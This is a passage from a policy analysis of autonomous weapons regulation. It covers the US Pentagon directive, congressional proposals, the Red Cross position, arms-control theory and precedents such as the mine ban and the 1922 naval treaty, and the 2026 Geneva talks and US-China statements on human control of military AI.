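| Defence of uncrewed vehicles | Supervised by an operator, only against objects |
| Non-lethal, such as jamming | Only against objects |

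A drone that homes in on a truck its pilot has marked is semi-autonomous. If it is instructed to attack any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, because under the directive, a type of target doesn't count as a specific group. The categories also depend on how the military intends to use a weapon. A drone whose software could choose targets counts as semi-autonomous if the military intends it to attack only those an operator has selected. A change of orders could make such a weapon autonomous overnight, though the directive would then require the senior review.

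The second exemption covers interceptors that defend a base against drones, the job where automation most clearly saved labour. The exemption is fairly safe as long as the targets are drones, because shooting one down by mistake rarely kills anyone. The risk is greater if crewed aircraft share the airspace, because an interceptor could hit one by mistake and kill the people aboard.

Critics and supporters of the directive agree that it doesn't prohibit much. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits on development. Outsiders also can't easily judge how strict the reviews are, because the Pentagon stayed quiet about them when DefenseScoop (2023) asked.

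### Newer American proposals and other rules

The June 2026 memorandum emphasizes responsibility more. According to the summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), commanders at every level remain personally accountable for meeting the memorandum's AI obligations, and the updated directive must ensure that autonomous weapons operate within the chain of command. Accountability gives commanders a reason to keep careful reviewers, but they are held to account after the attack. It is also a heavy burden on a commander whose superiors have provided one reviewer for 120 drones.

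In questions about the update, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would balance rapid adoption against the risk that an adversary manipulates autonomous weapons into killing friendly soldiers or civilians. A human reviewer is one safeguard against this, provided the reviewer has information the enemy hasn't also manipulated.

The Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill is more specific than the directive. As the Arms Control Association describes it, weapons would have to allow supervision, include a way to stop an attack and return to manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. But the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The testing office that would check the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

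Under a provision in the House draft, the Pentagon would need guidelines for AI that isn't itself a weapon but recommends targets or otherwise influences the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. CSIS wants to go further and treat the software that selects targets and directs drones as an autonomous weapon system. Otherwise a force could follow the rules for each drone while the important decisions took place in a program the rules didn't cover.

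Britain's policy, published in 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. Like the American wording, the phrase lets the armed forces decide how much review there should be.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, proposed firmer but non-binding limits in 2021. It wants governments to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people can't adequately predict. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where no civilians are present. It also wants limits on how long, how widely and how often these weapons can attack, and supervision by someone able to intervene in time.

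### Keeping the rule and shortening the review

Suppose the unit with 20 drones grows to 120 and keeps one reviewer, who spends five seconds on each target.

| Rule or proposal | Could the unit comply on paper? | What the rule would still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| A human "in the loop" | Yes | Attacks that nobody approved |
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Probably | Little, without a definition |
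| Limits on time and area in the US directive | Yes | Attacks outside those limits |
| Supervision, a way to stop and records, in the Senate draft | Probably | Loss of evidence about how the software chose |
| Red Cross ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Possibly, because a person approves each target | Attacks on people that nobody approved |

A five-second approval may even reduce scrutiny of the weapon. If an operator formally selects each target, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous under the American directive and avoids the senior review it would otherwise need. The military could therefore find it easier to keep a hurried reviewer than to admit that the software chooses the targets.

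Limits on area, time and type of target are less affected when operators are overstretched, because they don't depend on the operator's attention. A drone that can't leave a stretch of open sea won't attack a school, however tired its operator is. Such limits protect civilians less in a city, where civilians and soldiers may share a street.

An army's rules could also set a minimum review time per target or a maximum number of drones per reviewer, though a reviewer can look at a screen for a full minute without thinking. A better test would be to mix false targets in with the real ones and record how many the reviewer rejects, with a safeguard to prevent a launch if the reviewer approves a false target. In the 20-drone unit, one false target for every 50 real ones would provide nearly 60 tests a day and add about 2 percent to the reviewers' work.

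## Prospects for arms control when weapons are cheap

An army can test its own reviewers by slipping false targets into their work, but it can't test an enemy's reviewers this way. If it assigns soldiers to approve attacks and accepts the seconds of delay, it needs some reason to think its rivals do the same. A treaty could provide one, if enough governments want it and can tell who is breaking it. In November 2026 the main international talks on autonomous weapons ended without a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

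### Why low costs might prevent agreement

One argument is that if civilian parts are good enough for autonomous weapons, many states, companies and armed groups can build them, which makes limits harder to agree on and enforce.

There is good evidence that civilian parts are good enough for military AI. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukraine's military uses AI models with only millions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. These models are about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. They run on the Jetson Orin, a small computer with roughly one-fourteenth the power of the H200, a data-centre chip.

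Cheap parts may not be enough for everyone to build a large arsenal. Even the Pentagon's first small-drone orders ran late because of a component shortage, and an armed group that can build ten autonomous drones is a much smaller problem than an army that can build ten thousand.

The incentive to comply with a treaty weakens as the number of producers grows. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026), a preliminary working paper, describes the standard reasoning. Suppose breaking a treaty gains a state $10 million and does $100 million of harm, which all members share equally. With five members, a state that breaks the treaty bears $20 million of the harm and loses $10 million overall. With 50 members, it bears $2 million and gains $8 million overall. But a treaty can be useful without including every producer. If three large armies own most of the weapons, an agreement among them would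 provide most of the benefit.

The argument about software has four steps:

1. A remotely operated drone and an autonomous one can have the same body, camera and computer, and differ only in their software.
2. An inspector who looks at the drone from outside can't tell which it is.
3. An inspector who reads the software may learn how to defeat the drone.
4. So neither side will allow the inspection that the other side needs.

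The last two steps are based on a theory from *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that a rival could use the information to attack it. If no inspection meets both conditions, the states keep arming even though each would prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the disputes over Iraq's weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, in the competition between great powers before the Second World War, and in the Cold War.

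In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extend the theory to technologies that civilians also use. They ask how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how deeply the technology is embedded in a country's armed forces and economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is also deeply embedded, a close look exposes many other secrets. Target-recognition software poses both problems, since it resembles the software in a delivery drone and may share code with an army's other weapons.

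A treaty could avoid part of this problem by regulating attacks instead of drones. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep a sealed record of what the operator saw and ordered in each attack. The army would give outsiders only a short code computed from the record. If anyone later altered the record, the code would no longer match. The army would open the record only if somebody disputed the attack. This protects most secrets, but the record shows only that an operator pressed a key, which is weak evidence of judgment if the review took five seconds. An army could also hide an attack by not reporting it.

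The third argument is that a state short of soldiers gains more from autonomy, so it gives up more by accepting limits. How much more depends on the limit. In the drone unit described earlier, the army would need three more people under a treaty that required human approval, and 21 more under a ban on self-steering drones. A shortage of soldiers is therefore a good reason to refuse the ban, but not the approval rule.

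Early voting at the United Nations doesn't fit the manpower argument well either. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* lists the states that opposed or abstained on the first resolution on these weapons, in 2023. India, which has plenty of young people, voted against it. Japan and South Korea, which are short of young people, appear on neither list. However, the resolution only asked for views and a report, so a government could vote for it without giving up any drones.

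The difficulty of detecting violations and the benefit of committing them also reinforce each other. Let g be what a state gains each year by cheating undetected, and ℓ what it loses each year once others find out and abandon the treaty. If the state values next year's gains at a fraction δ of this year's, and detection takes T years, it complies only if

δ^T ≥ g / (g + ℓ)

With δ at 0.9, the results are:

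| Yearly gain from cheating | Longest detection time at which compliance still pays |
|---|---|
| Equal to the later yearly loss | 6.6 years |
| 3 times the loss | 2.7 years |
| 9 times the loss | 1 year |

A shortage of soldiers increases what an army gains by breaking an arms control agreement, so the army must expect quicker detection if it is to be deterred. Quick detection is harder with drones than it was with battleships, because an operator can load new software into a drone in minutes, while a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign attachés could watch.

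### Whether cheap force leads to more wars

Even a well-made treaty on human oversight would not address the risk that governments might fight more often if they spent less money and lost fewer lives doing so. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that a UN resolution of November 2025 listed "lowering the threshold for and escalation of conflicts" among the risks of autonomous weapons. Schneider and Macdonald's idea that a technology changes war when it lowers the political cost also supports this concern.

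There is some evidence that people support force more readily when it puts fewer soldiers at risk. In survey experiments, the political scientists James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found that Americans supported drone strikes more than sending ground troops. The United States also carried out years of drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, where its leaders didn't want to send large armies.

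But ground troops may be the wrong comparison. A president without drones can often use crewed aircraft or cruise missiles instead, and Bill Clinton used cruise missiles against al-Qaeda in 1998. Survey respondents, unlike a president, also don't have to deal with the consequences of a strike.

The best evidence on the other side suggests that losing a drone provokes less escalation than losing a crewed aircraft. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, a naval version of the Global Hawk. Donald Trump prepared to bomb Iranian targets in return, then called off the attack, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found that in war games with military and security professionals, teams that lost a drone generally retaliated less than teams that lost a crewed aircraft.

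Drones could lead governments to fly more risky missions while making each mission less likely to cause a serious clash. Suppose a government flies 100 risky missions a year with crewed aircraft, and 2 percent lead to a serious clash. With drones it flies 300, but only 1 percent lead to a clash because nobody dies when a drone goes down. It then expects three clashes a year instead of two. If it flew only 150 drone missions, it would expect 1.5. Nobody has good estimates of how many more missions real governments would fly with drones or how much the risk per mission would fall. The war games tested what happens after a loss, not how often leaders choose to launch missions.

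All of this evidence also comes from remotely operated aircraft, so it is about the effects of removing people from danger. Letting the machine choose the target might add to the risk in another way, because two autonomous systems could start a clash that neither government ordered.

### Cheap weapons that states did ban

Many states have banned anti-personnel mines, although the argument about producers implies that such a ban should have been impossible. Mines are among the cheapest weapons, many countries could make them, and an army could hide thousands in a shed. In the 1990s a mine could cost as little as $3, while the UN estimated that removing one cost $300 to $1,000. In December 1997, 122 states signed the ban in Ottawa, and membership later passed 160. Members have since destroyed more than 50 million mines from their stocks.

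The treaty prohibits mines that a person sets off by stepping on or approaching them but allows similar devices that a soldier detonates by hand, a distinction that matters for autonomous weapons. The Claymore, an American mine that fires steel balls in one direction, can be set off by a tripwire or by a soldier holding the trigger, and only the tripwire is illegal for members. Inspectors who found Claymores in a warehouse couldn't tell which way an army would use them.

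Members report their stocks every year, and campaigners and researchers look for new minefields and victims, so the treaty relies little on inspectors. This works tolerably well because mines leave evidence in the ground for decades and because many generals had come to think they were of little use. A 1996 study of 26 conflicts for the Red Cross had concluded that mines were rarely decisive. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty.

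The generals' view changed after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They cited the growing threat from Russia and Belarus, and said their forces needed freedom to choose their weapons. Finland announced two weeks later that it would also withdraw, and all five countries had left by the end of February 2026. Ukraine told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension. It pointed out that Russia had never joined and was using mines on a huge scale.

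The joint statement did not mention a shortage of soldiers. Manpower was probably a background concern for Finland, which has a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia and a population of under six million. Finland had joined the mine ban treaty only in 2012, after arguing for years that it needed mines to defend that border. Finnish officials also referred to Russia's use of infantry in Ukraine, and a minefield lets fewer defenders hold a longer line against infantry. But between joining and leaving the treaty, Finland's view of Russia changed while its population stayed about the same size.

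The price of mines had changed little, so it explains neither the ban on them nor the later withdrawals from the treaty. The threat of war explains the withdrawals well. A treaty on autonomous weapons might also hold for 25 years and then lose the members that expect to fight.

### When saving money favoured a treaty

High costs helped produce the Washington naval treaty of February 1922. The United States, Britain and Japan were each planning fleets of enormous battleships that none could easily afford so soon after the First World War. Japan was spending roughly a third of its national budget on its navy. The three agreed with France and Italy to limit the total tonnage of their battleships, in a ratio of 5 for the United States, 5 for Britain, 3 for Japan, and about 1.7 each for France and Italy. They scrapped ships, cancelled others under construction, and mostly stopped building new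 ones for ten years.

Each government saved money immediately and gave up only what its rivals also gave up. Battleships are too large to hide, so the governments could check compliance from outside, without inspectors aboard. Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict agreement when outside observation is sufficient.

Navies also spent some of the savings competing to build cruisers, because the treaty capped the size of these ships at 10,000 tons but not their number. A second treaty limited cruisers in 1930. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which ended two years later.

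For arms control, autonomous weapons look more like mines than battleships. They are cheap and, when small, easy to hide, and whether one breaks a rule may depend on how a soldier sets it up. But they are harder to ban than mines, because the armed forces that matter most expect them to be very useful. Mines seemed nearly worthless to the armies that gave them up under the Ottawa treaty.

The naval comparison does hold for total spending. The Pentagon's $53.6 billion request for uncrewed systems is a burden, even though a single $500 drone is not, and so is the cost of defending every base against a rival's drones. Rivals could save a great deal by buying fewer drones. A rule that only kept people in charge of attacks would save them almost nothing, because each side would still buy the drones and the defences. The financial motive that helped naval arms control in 1922 would therefore favour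 limits on the number of machines, which are the hardest limits to check for small drones.

### Geneva, 2026

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and separate protocols on weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. The CCW decides by consensus, so one government can block a proposal. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the CCW's expert group agreed in early September 2026 on a text defining these weapons, after talks that had long lacked a common definition. Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, calls the expert group's report heavily watered down in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

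The CCW's review conference followed in November. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged the conference to move towards a binding treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol. Campaigners counted 98 governments that supported one or were open to it.

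Løvold's account of the last night shows how the consensus rule works. Most governments had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put alternatives next to its main words, such as "consider and formulate" for "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone could explain, and later an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate".

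The expert group now has a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. Members will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference called the mandate a "significant step forward", but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. In August, the ICRC had published a working paper on what a binding treaty should contain (ICRC, 2026).

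Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names Israel as a third opponent. None of these stated positions mentions the cost of soldiers. Cost could still be an unstated motive, particularly for Russia, which has lost a great many soldiers in Ukraine. But all three countries have large drone programmes and enemies in mind, so they would have reason to avoid limits even if their soldiers were plentiful and cheap. The failure in Geneva shows that binding rules are weak, but it is poor evidence that personnel costs are the reason.

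The UN General Assembly needs only a majority to adopt a resolution. On 1 December 2025 it adopted one on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). The resolution urged the CCW to finish work on the elements of an instrument. In the 2026 vote in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, 163 states were in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In the committee's 2023 vote, 164 were. Support is broad but has hardly changed, and such resolutions aren't binding.

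The Assembly could, however, open its own treaty negotiations. The mine ban began similarly. In 1996 a CCW conference agreed only to restrict mines, and Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the CCW. They finished in 14 months because they didn't need Russia's consent, but without that consent the treaty has never bound Russia.

### What Washington and Beijing said

Together, the United States and China could limit a large share of the world's military AI. In September 2026 they agreed to start a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

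Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese account, published in Russian by Xinhua, was more general and did not mention military decisions. It said Xi had called on both countries to prevent risks from AI and keep it under human control at all times.

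Bessent's two statements have very different consequences. A rule that a person must take part in *any* military decision an AI makes would prohibit a drone that chooses which truck to attack, and perhaps a ship's gun in automatic mode. If the rule covers only *major* actions, a general could satisfy it by signing one order for 10,000 autonomous drones to attack. Bessent also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", a condition that probably every war so far would satisfy.

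Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Trump also rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting, according to Euronews (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

A closer precedent came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Keeping that promise requires almost no labour, since very few people take part in the decision, and both sides fear the same accident. Wider agreement is difficult even on this issue. In 2025 the First Committee approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command by 118 votes to 9, with France, Russia, Israel and North Korea among those against, according to the UN.

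### Four kinds of limit

Governments could ban autonomous weapons, set rules for their use, limit their targets or numbers, or restrict exports of the parts.

| Limit | Effect on an army's costs | How others could check |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all autonomous weapons | More staff, and lost attacks when links fail | Hardly at all beforehand, sometimes from wrecks |
| Rules on use, such as human approval | A few more staff per unit | Sealed records of disputed attacks |
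| Ban on targeting people | Little for air and ship defence, more for infantry combat | Victims, witnesses and wreckage |
| Caps on numbers | Savings, if rivals comply | Satellites for ships and large aircraft, almost nothing for small drones |
| Export controls | Dearer parts | Customs records, serial numbers in wrecks |

A complete ban on autonomous weapons would include the automatic guns that defend ships against missiles, so a navy that complied might lose a ship. Few governments will sign such a ban, and any that did would have a strong reason to cheat. Requiring human approval for attacks, except in defence against missiles and drones, would put armed forces at much less of a disadvantage. However, a drone whose link to its operator was jammed would have to abandon an attack that an enemy's drone might complete without approval.

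A ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the ICRC has called for since 2021, is the proposal most like the mine treaty. It would still let armies automate the defence of bases against drones, where the labour savings are clearest. Investigators could look for violations where people had died, but they would have trouble proving that software rather than a remote pilot had chosen the victim. An army could also claim that its drone had aimed at a truck rather than its driver.

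Whether a cap on numbers is practical depends almost entirely on the size of the weapons. If a small drone in its box takes up a twentieth of a cubic metre, 10,000 of them fit into eight large shipping containers. An inspector would have to search every warehouse in the country to find them, and Coe and Vaynman expect states to refuse that kind of access. Large uncrewed ships and aircraft are easier to cap because satellites can count many of them, and they cost enough for a cap to save a lot of money. A naval treaty for uncrewed warships is therefore at least conceivable.

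Export controls are the easiest to start because they don't require a rival's consent, but they may not raise costs enough to matter. If a guidance module raises a $500 drone's hit rate from 30% to 70%, an army should be willing to pay up to about $670 for the module. Controls would have to raise the price of a $100 module almost sevenfold before the army went back to unguided drones. Controls also let some weapons through if a large supplier stays outside them, as China did when its exports spread armed drones after 2011.

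American controls on AI have concentrated on the most powerful chips, which small targeting models don't need. Gupta and Reddie criticise this focus and point out that the rules are unstable. The Commerce Department issued a broad framework in January 2025 and announced within four months that it would rescind it. By December, the government was allowing approved Chinese customers to buy the H200 chip. Gupta and Reddie would instead test what a system can do, whatever hardware it runs on. One of their examples is a data set of Chinese origin for training software to find radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Testers could identify the resulting program as a weapon even if it ran on a very small computer, but they would first have to obtain a copy.
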